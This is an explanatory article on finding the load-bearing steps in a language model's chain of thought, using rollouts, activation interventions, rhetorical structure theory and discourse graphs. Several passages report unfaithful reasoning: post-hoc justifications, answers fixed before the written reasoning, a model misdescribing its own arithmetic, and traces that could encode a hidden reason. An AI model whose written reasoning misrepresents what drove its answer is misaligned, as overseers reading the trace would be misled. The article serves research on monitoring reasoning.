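# Finding the load-bearing steps in a language model's chain of thought

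## What it means for a reasoning step to drive an answer

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as reasoning before it gives its final answer. Some models write one because the user asks them to work step by step. Others, known as reasoning models, are trained to write one. Writing a chain of thought raises accuracy on problems that take several steps, such as competition mathematics, and gives people a plain-language text to read. A trace is a single chain of thought, and a step is one unit of a trace, usually a sentence.

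Only some steps in a chain of thought affect the answer. A reader can try to identify them from how the sentences relate, for instance which sentence supports or corrects which. An experimenter can alter a step, or the model's activations while it processes that step, and check whether the answer changes. The two approaches often identify different steps, partly because "the step that matters" has several meanings.

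A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities (called sampling), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that only the sequence carries information from one run to the next. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard in each interval. The person can use earlier work only if it is on the board. Similarly, the model's written steps can affect its answer because later runs take them as input.

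Because sampling is random, the same question produces different traces and sometimes different answers. If an experimenter cuts a trace after some step and lets the model continue to a final answer, the continuation is called a rollout. Over a hundred rollouts from the same point, the share that ends in each answer is the answer distribution at that point. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is inadequate for claims about cause, since it is one draw from many possible ones. Whether a step mattered depends on the traces that would have followed without it.

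A step is load-bearing if its presence or content changes the model's answer. The term is unclear unless we specify the test, because deleting a step, replacing it, and altering the model's internal representation of it can give three different results.

### A constructed trace

The following trace is a constructed example. The question is how many bits (binary digits) the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal (base-16) digit corresponds to four bits.

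- S1: "Five digits of four bits, so 20."
- S2: "Let me check through decimal."
- S3: "It is 419,430."
- S4: "2^18 is 262,144 and 2^19 is 524,288."
- S5: "So 19 bits."
- S6: "The leading 6 is 0110, and its first zero does not count."
- S7: "The answer is 19."

The problem and the general course of the reasoning come from a real transcript in Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), *Thought Anchors*. The model was DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, and the problem was one of ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. In the real transcript, the model arrives at 20 bits in sentence 8, switches to decimal in sentence 13 and reaches 19 bits in sentence 41. In sentence 66, it attributes the discrepancy to the leading zeros.

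### Five properties that come apart

A step can have any of five properties, and none of them guarantees the others.

- A step is logically needed if the argument for the answer fails without it.
- A step is central in the text if the wording presents it as a main point that other steps serve.
- A step is answer-changing if the answers would tend to come out differently with another step in its place.
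- The model reads a step if it uses the step's content when it computes the answer.
- A step is a true report if it states something that in fact led the model to the answer.

Whether a step is logically necessary depends on the line of argument. S5 needs both S3 and S4, because 419,430 has 19 bits by virtue of lying between those two powers of two. But S1 and S6 together also give 19, by subtracting one from twenty. The model may therefore still answer 19 after S3 is deleted, so a deletion test can make reasoning with backups look decorative. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) bounds the effect of a deletion: if a model has *k* independent routes, each sufficient for the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them.

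S5 or S7 is probably the most central step in the text. Anyone summarising the trace would keep one of them and drop S2, which contains no arithmetic and reads like an aside. (Rhetorical structure theory, which analyses a text as a tree of clauses joined by named relations, provides a procedure for making such judgements.) But the answer is already settled by S7. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the answer at the end of each step and found that traces typically cross a sharp boundary, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ends. The steps after it don't change the probability of the final answer. In the constructed trace, the boundary would fall at S5 or earlier.

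S2 is the best candidate for an answer-changing step. In the real transcript, sentence 13 had the largest effect on the answer when the experimenters let the model write something else in its place. Bogdan and colleagues print five of the alternatives. Two start converting the number and lead to the right answer, while the other three lead to a wrong one. One of those three begins by noting that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary. That fact explains why the answer is 19, yet it did not help in that rollout. Five rollouts prove little, but they illustrate how much a step's usefulness can depend on where it comes and what the model does next.

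Suppose that 60 of 100 rollouts from the bare question end in 19, and that the figure falls to 40 after S1 and rises to 90 after S2. It may then stay at 90 through S3 and S4, because a model that has begun the conversion gets the arithmetic right nearly every time. S3 is logically needed for S5, but in this example it doesn't raise the chance of success. Bogdan and colleagues make the same distinction between planning sentences, which start a computation, and sentences that carry out a computation the plan has already determined.

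*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures a step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of reaching a given answer, compared with the average continuation from that point. A step can be logically needed and still have zero advantage. In the paper's limiting case, a strong model evaluates a Boolean expression, such as "(true and false) or false". It writes "true and false is false" and then answers "false". The model reaches the right answer in every rollout, wherever the experimenter cuts the trace, so the probability of success is 1 both before and after the step. The step adds nothing to that probability because the model would have written it anyway. But if the model had written "true and false is true", it might well have answered "true". Du and colleagues regard the zero as informative rather than as a flaw, and for their purpose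 it is, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the step.

Whether the model reads a step is also a separate question from whether the step affects the answer. S2 affects the answer through the steps it leads to. To write S5, the model needs the number in S3 and the powers of two in S4, but it may not use S2 again. If the value in S3 is corrupted, the model may read it, recompute it and still answer 19.

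Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared the two kinds of test on the same items. Their tasks were chains of two to six lookups among invented words, and the model, Qwen3-4B, stated each intermediate result. When they replaced a stated result in the text, the final answer switched to the one that the replacement implied in 88.2% of cases. When they instead replaced the model's internal values at that point in the trace, the answer switched in 76.9% of cases. They reserve the term "causally load-bearing" for steps that pass the internal test, but a step can pass one test and fail the other. The gap may reflect a difference between the interventions rather than steps that the model left unread, since editing the text changes the input to every layer of the network, whereas the internal replacement leaves the original values in the earlier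 layers.

S6 gives a good, correct reason why the number has 19 bits, but it doesn't report how the model got that answer. The model had already written 19 in S5, by way of decimal, so S6 justifies the answer after the fact. Even S3 to S5 could be misleading if the answer was already fixed before the model wrote them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found something similar in two large models. On easy recall questions, they could decode the final answer from the models' internal activations far earlier than a monitor could identify it from the text. On difficult questions, the models' reasoning looked much more genuine.

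### Text that affects an answer without explaining it

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A step can change the answer without explaining it, as an example from Levy and colleagues shows. A simple program computes the sixth Catalan number (the Catalan numbers are a sequence that turns up in counting problems) by writing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It calculates each number from the ones before, so altering an early entry would alter the result. But "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" does not explain 42, because the formula appears nowhere in it. A second program could add ten to everything it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract the ten whenever it reads a number back. It would work just as well, but a reader who took its notes at face value would misread every number. These examples show only what is possible, and experiments are needed to find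 out how often language models use words in a private sense.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known case in which a model gave a false account of how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. The model gave this description after answering, so the case is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

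Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements:

- Causal relevance: altering a step should matter to the conclusion. If the opposite of S4 would leave the answer at 19, S4 fails.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion should rest on the stated reasoning and not on some ulterior factor, such as a hint in the prompt.
- Completeness: the text should disclose all the critical causes, though it need not list every internal operation.
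- Soundness: the steps should follow proper standards of reasoning.

They treat all four as necessary but concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. S1 may be an example, because it is wrong but may be exactly how the model first arrived at 20. They also describe a failure that is easy to miss on a quick reading. A model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. The answer is right, but following the written steps would not produce it.

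Many experiments on faithfulness only test whether the answer depends entirely on the text. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to be a true report. On an easy question, the model may work out the answer in a single run and then write both the reasoning and the answer from that result. Editing the reasoning would not change the answer, yet the reasoning could still be accurate. Conversely, a trace could state one reason for an answer while encoding a different one in the same text. The answer would then depend entirely on the text, but the stated reason would be false. The argument is sound, so even a careful test of which steps are load-bearing cannot settle faithfulness by itself.

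### What counts as one step

These judgements depend on how the reasoning is divided into steps. In the invented example above, S1 lowers the chance of reaching 19 from 60% to 40%, and S2 raises it to 90%. An analyst who treats S1 and S2 as one step will see only a helpful step that raises the chance by 30 points, and will miss both the mistake and the recovery. Dividing a sentence into smaller steps can also help, because replacing all of S4 cannot show which of its two facts the model used.

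The smallest unit is the token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers from each token and found single tokens that changed the outcome. On one question, the answer distribution favoured the correct name, Robin Tunney, until a particular token, after which it collapsed to a wrong name, Mia Sara. Some of these forks were punctuation marks, which are hard to interpret as reasoning steps. Traces also contain far more tokens than sentences, averaging 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences in *Thought Anchors*. Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence for that paper as a compromise because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. Clauses, the usual units of rhetorical structure theory, are between tokens and sentences in size.

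Researchers often split a trace into paragraphs because models tend to put a blank line between thoughts. *TRACES* (2026), a review of ways to split a trace, finds that paragraphs are the most common choice but that there is no consensus on what a step is. Paragraphs are often good enough. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), 82.2% of them contained only one kind of mental process. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead raised the share of such units from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the number of units per trace from 112 to 182.

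When a reasoning trace is split into steps, small technical decisions can matter more than the principle used to define a step. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) instructed models to put each step on its own line but split the traces at blank lines. The median trace came out as 2 units instead of 8 for Mistral, and as 7 instead of 25 for another model. Chunk length also matters when traces are cut by length. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used estimates of step importance to train models towards shorter reasoning, and accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 86.5% with chunks of 350 tokens and 83.6% with chunks of 150. A figure such as "2% of steps are load-bearing" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a step.

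### Reading or intervening

A person or another model can read a trace in one pass, but intervening on it takes far more work. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 rollouts for each sentence, or about 14,400 for an average trace. Du and colleagues split traces into steps at blank lines and used 50 rollouts per step. They calculate that detecting a 0.1 change in probability by comparing only two neighbouring points could take about 392 rollouts at each point, so they pooled results from neighbouring steps. Tests of the model's internals need fewer rollouts but require access to its weights.

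Judging from the text alone which steps drive an answer has worked poorly so far. Du and colleagues show two steps from one trace on a geometry problem, both of which raise the possibility of an earlier mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Steps like the second are rare. They made up 1.8% of the steps of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its extended thinking mode switched off. When Du and colleagues asked language models to find these steps from the text, the models did better than chance but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements.

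*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek et al., 2026) instead defines a step as important if the model cannot reach the correct answer without it. A strong language model reading the text classified at most 60% of steps correctly, while a small classifier using the reasoning model's activations classified at least 80% correctly. The procedure that labeled the steps also used the reasoning model's internals, which may bias the comparison, although the researchers repeated the comparison with other labels as a control.

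People did no better. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 participants which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But the test was hard. In one item, the correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Deleting it only changed the sentence the model wrote next, which need not change the answer.

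A researcher studying one puzzling trace can run thousands of rollouts, but someone who monitors every output of a deployed model can't, and has to rely on reading the traces. Far fewer rollouts would be necessary if some feature of the text could narrow a trace of 144 sentences to the handful worth testing. The relations between sentences are an obvious place to look, and linguists had methods for describing them long before language models wrote any reasoning.

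## Parsing a trace with rhetorical structure theory

In 1988, William Mann and Sandra Thompson proposed rhetorical structure theory (RST) to describe how the parts of a text fit together. An RST analysis is a tree whose leaves are short pieces of text, usually clauses. Each branching point joins neighbouring pieces under a named relation, such as evidence, elaboration or concession, and the tree marks which of the joined pieces is more central. Since the 1990s, researchers in automatic summarisation have used these markings to rank a document's sentences by importance, and the same procedure can rank the steps of a reasoning trace.

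### Units, relations and the tree

*eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory and summarises the original version. The smallest pieces of text are elementary discourse units. Relations join adjacent spans of text into larger spans, which can be joined in the same way until one span covers the whole document. In most relations, one span is the nucleus, which carries the main content, and the other is the satellite, which a reader could do without. Some relations, such as lists and contrasts, join equal spans, each of which is a nucleus.

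Linguists use these two sentences as an example: "Max fell. John pushed him." Most readers understand that the push caused the fall, even though no word such as "because" links the sentences. An analyst would probably join them by a causal relation, with the fall as the nucleus and the push as the satellite. The choice of nucleus depends on what the writer seems to want the reader to take away, so in a story about John's temper the push might be the nucleus.

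The usual check on nuclearity is deletion. A text should still make sense and keep its main point when an analyst removes the satellites, but removing the nuclei leaves the satellites with nothing to support. This property made the theory attractive for summarisation, because a program could shorten a text by removing satellites and everything beneath them in the tree. However, this check concerns what a reader would understand, while deleting a step from a trace and rerunning the model tests how the step affects the model's output. The two tests may give different results.

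An RST parser is a program that builds the tree. It segments the text, decides which spans to join, and labels each join.

Dividing a trace into units depends on conventions. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) includes a prompt, adapted from published annotation guidelines, that takes a language model through the steps of an RST analysis in order. Under its rules, units are generally clauses and sentences, and each must contain a verb. S4 in the constructed trace is two units because it states two powers of two in coordinated clauses, and S6 is also two units. S1 ("Five digits of four bits, so 20") and S5 ("So 19 bits") contain no verb, so an analyst would have to relax the rule for clipped notes like these.

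Attachment is harder because several trees can fit the same words. Marcu (1997), in *The Rhetorical Parsing, Summarization, and Generation of Natural Language Texts*, gives the example of a sentence from an article about Mars, which states that only the midday sun in the tropics can thaw ice, but any water would evaporate almost instantly because of the low atmospheric pressure. The "because" phrase could attach to the evaporation alone or to the whole contrast between thawing and evaporating. Marcu's parser also could not determine whether the phrase stated a cause or offered evidence, so it found four valid trees for this three-unit sentence.

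The parser labels a join by naming the relation and marking the nucleus. The best-known RST corpus, a set of Wall Street Journal articles, has 78 relations, which parser developers often merge into 16 classes. The corpus that Zeldes and colleagues annotated has 32 relations. Connectives such as "but" mark only a minority of relations. Even counting punctuation, syntax and repeated words, Zeldes and colleagues found a signal for only 63% of relations. A parser also has to learn labeling conventions as well as the language. Sediqin and Argamon (2026), in *RAG-RST*, point out that the same two clauses can be elaboration or background depending on the writer's purpose, and that annotators set the boundary between the two labels by convention.

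### From a tree to a ranking

Marcu turned the tree into a ranking by means of promotion sets. The promotion set of a leaf is the leaf itself. The promotion set of a larger span is that of its nucleus, or the union of the sets if the span has several nuclei. Central units therefore rise through the tree, and a satellite's units stop where the satellite attaches. A unit's score depends on the highest point it reaches:

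score(*u*) = *D* − *d*(*u*)

Here *D* is the number of levels in the tree, and *d*(*u*) is the number of levels between the root and the highest span whose promotion set contains *u*.

Marcu's *From discourse structures to text summaries*, published the same year, works through the Mars article, whose tree has six levels. "Mars experiences frigid weather conditions" reaches the root and scores 6. The statement that most Martian weather involves blowing dust or carbon dioxide reaches one level below the root and scores 5. The phrase about low atmospheric pressure stays at its own leaf, five levels below the root, and scores 1. It explains why the water evaporates, but a summary of Martian weather can omit it. This kind of ranking tends to put reasons below the claims they support.

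To test whether the ranking matched readers' judgements, Marcu asked 13 graduate students to rate 160 units from five *Scientific American* articles by their importance for a summary. A majority of the students rated 36 units as very important. Two linguists who knew the theory then drew trees for the articles, and Marcu selected the top-scoring units from each tree. The selections included 56% of the units the students considered very important (recall), and 66% of the selected units were among those 36 (precision). Random selection scored about 26% on both. With whole sentences as units, recall was 66% to 69% and precision 75% to 82%, compared with 38% for random selection.

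This is good evidence that nuclei are what readers consider important, at least in five well-written articles. Nuclearity still missed part of what readers valued, and Marcu later reached the conclusion stated in the title of *To build text summaries of high quality, nuclearity is not sufficient* (1998). Neither experiment tested what had caused the writers to reach their conclusions.

### The constructed trace as a tree

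The constructed trace is short enough to parse by hand. For simplicity, each sentence is one unit, including S4 and S6. One plausible tree comes from six joins:

- S3 and S4 are equal partners that supply the numbers. Their span promotes both.
- S3–S4 is evidence for S5 ("So 19 bits"). The nucleus is S5, so S3–S5 promotes S5.
- S2 ("Let me check through decimal") is a satellite that prepares the reader for S3–S5. S2–S5 promotes S5.
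- S1 gives the count that S2–S5 replaces, which makes it the satellite of an antithesis. S1–S5 promotes S5.
- S6, about the leading zero, explains why the two counts differ. It is a satellite of S1–S5, and S1–S6 promotes S5.
- S1–S6 is evidence for S7 ("The answer is 19"). The whole trace promotes S7.

The tree has seven levels, which gives these scores:

| Unit | Highest span that promotes it | Levels below the root | Score |
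|---|---|---|---|
| S7 | S1–S7 | 0 | 7 |
| S5 | S1–S6 | 1 | 6 |
| S6 | S6 alone | 2 | 5 |
| S1 | S1 alone | 3 | 4 |
| S2 | S2 alone | 4 | 3 |
| S3 and S4 | S3–S4 | 5 | 2 |

The ranking is sensible for summarising the trace but seems much less useful for identifying what produced the answer. It places S2 near the bottom, although its counterpart had the largest effect on the answer in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment. It also puts S7 first and S6 third, although the model had reached 19 before it wrote either.

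Other analysts might draw the tree differently. If S7 only restates S5, the two could be treated as equally central and tie for first place. An analyst might also treat S2 as the main point of its span, with S3–S5 carrying out the purpose it states. S2 would then rise to S1–S6 and score 6, while S5 would fall to 3. The deletion check counts against that reading, because the trace remains intelligible without S2. Still, this one choice of nucleus would move S2 from near the bottom of the ranking to second place.

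Using promotion scores to find load-bearing steps assumes that the steps presented as central in the text, which score highest, are also the ones whose replacement changes the answer most. This is somewhat plausible because a relation such as evidence resembles a dependency between steps, and language models learned to write from human texts, where the wording often shows what the argument depends on. But RST defines centrality by what a reader needs. A sentence that starts a computation is easy to leave out of a finished account, even though it may determine which computation takes place.

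A weaker version of the hypothesis would use the relation labels as well as the nuclei. Marcu noticed that the type of relation seemed to correlate with a unit's importance to readers. Similarly, the preparation label might predict a large effect on the answer, even though a unit with that label is a satellite. A later section covers the experiments that compare discourse structure with causal tests.

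### How accurately parsers build the tree

Nobody can draw trees by hand for thousands of traces, so the hypothesis is useful only if a program can parse the traces. In 1997, Marcu's parser agreed with two linguists less than they agreed with each other. Across the five articles, the linguists' importance scores had a rank correlation of 0.798, while the parser's scores correlated with theirs at 0.480 and 0.449.

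Language models have made some of the work easy. Many researchers consider segmentation nearly solved, at about 90% F1, so *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) left it out of the 52 datasets it assembled to test what models know about discourse. (F1 is a score that combines precision and recall, with 100% or 1 being perfect.) The reasoning models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 series and GPT-5-mini, did well at arithmetic with dates and times but struggled to classify rhetorical relations. A model can therefore write long chains of reasoning without being good at naming the relations between sentences. The benchmark did not test whether models can build RST trees, and stronger models have appeared since.

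Sediqin and Argamon tested labels and trees separately. Given only a pair of units from the Wall Street Journal corpus, the 8-billion-parameter base version of LLaMA-3 reached an F1 of 0.794 for nuclearity and 0.738 for the relation. When they retrieved 50 similar pairs from another corpus and showed them to the model with the correct labels, the scores rose to 0.846 and 0.788 without any further training. The gain supports their view that the model had lacked knowledge of the annotators' conventions more than an understanding of the text. Current models could probably score higher, because this one is small by late-2026 standards, although they call it strong.

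A good score on pairs does not guarantee a good tree. Sediqin and Argamon used a shift-reduce parser, which reads units from left to right and keeps unfinished spans on a stack. At each step, it either adds the next unit to the stack or joins the top two spans and labels the join. If it joins the wrong spans early, every later join above them builds on that mistake. On the 38 test articles, their best parser scored 0.892 for grouping the right spans, 0.791 when nuclearity also had to be correct, 0.711 for grouping and relation, and 0.674 for all three.

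Even these figures may overstate the parser's accuracy. Its relation score is well above the 0.571 that Zeldes and colleagues cite for agreement between human annotators, so the two numbers probably use different metrics. Newspaper articles are also an easy case. When Zeldes and colleagues ran an older parser on a corpus of 12 genres, including conversations, video blogs and textbooks, it scored 0.620 for grouping and 0.482 for grouping, nuclearity and relation together, even with the correct units supplied.

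Parsing errors accumulate as the tree grows. A binary tree over seven units has six joins. If each were fully correct with probability 0.674, independently of the others, the whole tree would be correct roughly 9% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and some don't change the ranking. A wrong relation name, for example, leaves the promotion sets unchanged as long as the nucleus is right. But S5's second place depends on four successive choices of nucleus. With the better pairwise figure of 0.846, and treating F1 as if it were accuracy, all four would be correct about 51% of the time. In a trace of 144 sentences, even a perfectly balanced tree has seven or eight joins between a leaf and the root, and seven choices in a row would all be correct about 31% of the time.

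A single parsing error can badly distort the ranking. Suppose the parser builds the tree above but makes S1 the nucleus of S1–S5, treating S2–S5 as an elaboration of the first count. S1 then rises to S1–S6 and scores 6, while S5 drops to 4. S1, with its wrong count of 20, would rank second even though the trace ends in 19.

### Why a single tree fits a trace badly

These difficulties would remain even with a perfect parser, because the tree format loses information about a trace. Each span attaches in only one place, and links cannot cross. If one link joins S1 and S6, no other link can join S5 and S7. The constructed trace needs both links, because S6 explains what was wrong with the count in S1 and S7 repeats the result in S5. The tree above avoids the crossing by attaching S6 to the whole of S1–S5, so it doesn't show that S6 is about the mistake in S1.

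*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) represents traces as graphs instead of trees, and estimates that a ban on crossings would require removing about 42.6% of the links in its dataset. The figure depends on the paper's rule that a step's incoming links should supply enough context to judge the step, and a scheme with fewer links would lose fewer. The estimate still suggests that crossings are common in traces.

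RST's labels also fit reasoning traces poorly, because linguists developed RST by studying finished texts, whose writers rarely show themselves checking an intermediate result or abandoning an approach. Lee and colleagues note that verification is rare in the news and argumentative writing for which linguists designed the existing schemes. RST has relations for evaluating a statement and for the means of doing something, but none for starting a check on an earlier step or returning to try another method. In the constructed trace, S2 opens a check that overturns S1, but its RST label is "preparation", which an analyst might also give to a section heading.

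RST relations also run in both directions through a text. A writer can state a claim, then support it, and can revise the claim after finding the support. A language model writing a trace cannot revise earlier text, and Lee and colleagues compare its output with improvised speech. For a reader, S6 supports the 19 in S5, but S6 did not exist when the model wrote S5. Anyone who treats the links of an RST tree as causes would have to discard or reverse those that point backwards, and the promotion scores don't distinguish them from links that point forwards.

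Parsers may also misidentify a trace's main point because it usually comes at the end. Marcu's parser ranked valid trees higher the more they branched to the right, because writers usually put the most important idea first and then elaborate on it. A tree's weight was the sum, over all its joins, of the depth of the right branch minus the depth of the left. By this rule, the tree for the constructed trace has a weight of −5, while a tree over seven units that always branches to the right has a weight of 15. Current parsers don't use the rule, but many are trained on news articles, which also tend to begin with the main point.

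### What enhanced RST repairs

Zeldes and colleagues designed enhanced RST (eRST) to address several long-standing criticisms of the theory. The analyst first draws an ordinary RST tree, then adds secondary links that may cross one another, run in either direction, or give a second relation between spans the tree already joins. The analyst also marks the words or punctuation that signal each relation, so readers can see the evidence for a label.

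Zeldes and colleagues keep annotators consistent by allowing a secondary link only where the text clearly signals it, either with a connective, such as "but", that matches no relation in the tree or with one of a few unambiguous grammatical constructions. Secondary links make up 3.37% of the relations in their corpus, ranging from 1.95% in how-to guides to 6.56% in video blogs. Video blogs often have the loose, running style of a reasoning trace, so traces might contain more of these links than edited prose does.

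The condition would exclude some links that matter in reasoning. For example, S6 corrects S1 without a "but" or any other connective that refers back to it, so eRST would not permit a link between them. eRST also keeps the same relation names for secondary links, so it has no labels for verification or backtracking. Its main tree is the same as in ordinary RST, so the nuclei and promotion scores do not change. Replacing RST with eRST would therefore give a fuller description of the constructed trace but leave the ranking of its steps unchanged.

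Secondary links are also hard to parse automatically. Zeldes and colleagues built a system that, given the correct main tree, scored 0.174 at finding these links with the right direction and label. When the tree came from a parser, the score fell to 0.030. They present the system as a rough proof of concept, trained on fewer than a thousand examples of such links. A newer model might do much better, but it would still depend on getting the main tree right first.

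No published study appears to run an RST parser on the reasoning traces of language models. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) discusses RST and eRST as background to a task on the structure of reasoning. Sediqin and Argamon suggest that discourse structure could make the reasoning in generated text easier to inspect, but they tested their parser only on news. The accuracy of RST parsers on traces is therefore unknown. Researchers who label the links between steps have mostly devised their own relations instead of using the RST tree, as in ReasoningFlow and *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

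## Discourse graphs built for reasoning traces

A discourse graph consists of labelled steps joined by labelled arrows from earlier steps to later ones. Any step can have several arrows in and out. In ReasoningFlow, the scheme by Lee and colleagues, the labels also cover checking and backtracking. An analyst can start from a trace's final answer, follow the arrows backwards and collect the steps that the answer appears to rest on. These steps are candidates for the load-bearing ones, and finding them requires no rollouts.

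### Steps and arrows in ReasoningFlow

Most steps in ReasoningFlow are whole sentences, but annotators split a sentence when its clauses have different functions. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two steps, because the first clause gives a result and the second plans a check. Each step gets one of eight labels:

- Planning: what the model will do next, such as "Let me calculate the numerator".
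- Fact: outside knowledge that doesn't depend on the problem, such as the value of 2^10.
- Reasoning: something new that follows from earlier steps.
- Restatement: a repetition of the question or an earlier step.
- Assumption: a premise that may be false, as in a proof by contradiction.
- Example: a concrete instance of a general idea.
- Reflection: an opinion about earlier steps, such as "This is confusing".
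- Conclusion: an answer to the question, whether provisional or final.

The question itself is a separate node with the label Context. The fourteen arrow labels fall into four groups:

| Group | Arrow labels |
|---|---|
| Reason | infer (premise to result), execute (plan to the step that carries it out), restate (original to repetition), elaborate-fact (general fact to a more specific one), exemplify (idea to example) |
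| Plan | proceed (a step to the plan it motivates), verify (a step to the plan to check it), decompose (plan to a smaller part of it), backtrack (plan to an alternative plan) |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain (a step to a comment on it) |
| Validate | support (a step to a separately derived step with the same content), attack (a step to one that contradicts or corrects it) |

The infer label deliberately covers several RST relations, including cause, explanation and condition, because checking whether a step follows from its premises works the same way for each.

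Each arrow runs from one step to a step the model wrote later, but an arrow doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier step influenced the later one. Because arrows only run forward, the graph has no loops, so tracing the arrows backward from any step always ends.

Annotators link each step only to the smallest set of earlier steps needed to judge it, so the graphs are sparse. Each step had 1.3 to 2.0 incoming arrows on average, depending on the model and dataset.

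### How people and language models draw the graph

Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two people working independently on each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.885 for step labels and 0.919 for arrows. Two annotators agreed on an arrow if they gave it the same label or if both left the two steps unlinked. Values above 0.8 usually count as reliable. However, the annotators had helped develop the scheme and all worked from the same division into steps, so newcomers would probably agree less.

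Lee and colleagues then used language models to annotate 1,260 traces containing about 247,700 steps. Five models had written the traces in response to competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and debate topics. The annotation had three stages:

1. Segment the trace. A program splits the text into paragraphs, and a language model divides those into steps.
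2. Label the steps. A language model labels all the steps together, then identifies the conclusions in a second pass, because a single pass sometimes left a trace without one.
3. Find the arrows. For each step, a language model picks the earlier steps it depends on and labels each arrow. The step's own label limits the choice, so only a Reflection can receive a "positive" arrow, for instance.

On the manually annotated traces, Gemini 3 Flash achieved an F1 of 0.865 for step labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved 0.646 for arrows. Agreement on arrows between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human annotators was also well below agreement between people, with an alpha of 0.677 compared with 0.919. The annotations in the large dataset may be somewhat worse than these scores suggest, because the researchers had to use Flash for the arrows in 289 traces after Pro's service repeatedly failed, and Flash's F1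 for arrows was only 0.583.

A person also reviewed 30 of the automatic graphs and corrected the mistakes. The F1 for arrows was 0.869 against the corrected versions. But a reviewer may accept a plausible arrow they would not have drawn themselves, and Lee and colleagues expect that annotation from scratch would give a lower figure.

The lower accuracy for arrows makes tracing a path less reliable. If each arrow were correct with probability 0.646, independently of the others, a path of three arrows would be entirely correct 27% of the time, and a path of five 11% of the time. At 0.869, this would rise to 66% and 50%. These estimates are too pessimistic in some ways, because an arrow with the wrong label still joins the right steps, and several paths may connect a step to the answer. But one missing arrow can cut off a whole branch, and one false arrow can connect an abandoned branch to the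 answer.

Repeated annotation can remove some of the random errors. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, used a simpler graph in which one step supports another, contradicts it or is independent of it. They asked a language model for the full set of links many times, until the estimated link probabilities were stable. They typically kept a supporting link only if the share of responses calling it support exceeded the share calling it contradiction by at least 0.4. Repetition can't correct a misreading that the model makes every time.

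### Walking back from the conclusion

One plausible ReasoningFlow graph of the constructed trace, with each sentence as one step, is:

| Step | Label | Incoming arrows |
|---|---|---|
| S1: "Five digits of four bits, so 20." | Conclusion | infer from the question |
| S2: "Let me check through decimal." | Planning | verify from S1 |
| S3: "It is 419,430." | Reasoning | infer from the question, execute from S2 |
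| S4: "2^18 is 262,144 and 2^19 is 524,288." | Fact | none |
| S5: "So 19 bits." | Conclusion | infer from S3 and S4, attack from S1 |
| S6: "The leading 6 is 0110, and its first zero does not count." | Reasoning | infer from the question, attack from S1 |
| S7: "The answer is 19." | Conclusion | support from S5, attack from S1 |

S1 is a Conclusion because the model gives 20 as an answer before checking it. The scheme requires an arrow between any two conclusions about the same question, so S1 attacks both S5 and S7. The graph also contains the two crossing links that the RST tree could not represent, S1 to S6 and S5 to S7.

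To find candidate steps, an analyst can use this procedure:

1. Start a list with the final conclusion.
2. For each step on the list, add the source of every incoming arrow except the attack arrows, since a step that the conclusion contradicts is not one of its premises.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The walk goes from S7 to S5, then to S3 and S4. It follows the execute arrow from S3 to S2 and the verify arrow from S2 to S1. S6 is not on the list because no later step uses it.

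The walk therefore drops S6, which the RST ranking placed third. It keeps S2, the best candidate for an answer-changing step, because the graph records that S3 carries out S2's plan. The RST ranking placed S2 near the bottom.

The result depends on which arrows the analyst follows. With only infer and support arrows, the walk would stop at S3 and S4 and miss S2 again, because S2 is a plan rather than a premise. Lee and colleagues don't specify which arrow types they follow when they trace steps to conclusions, although the choice could change their results considerably.

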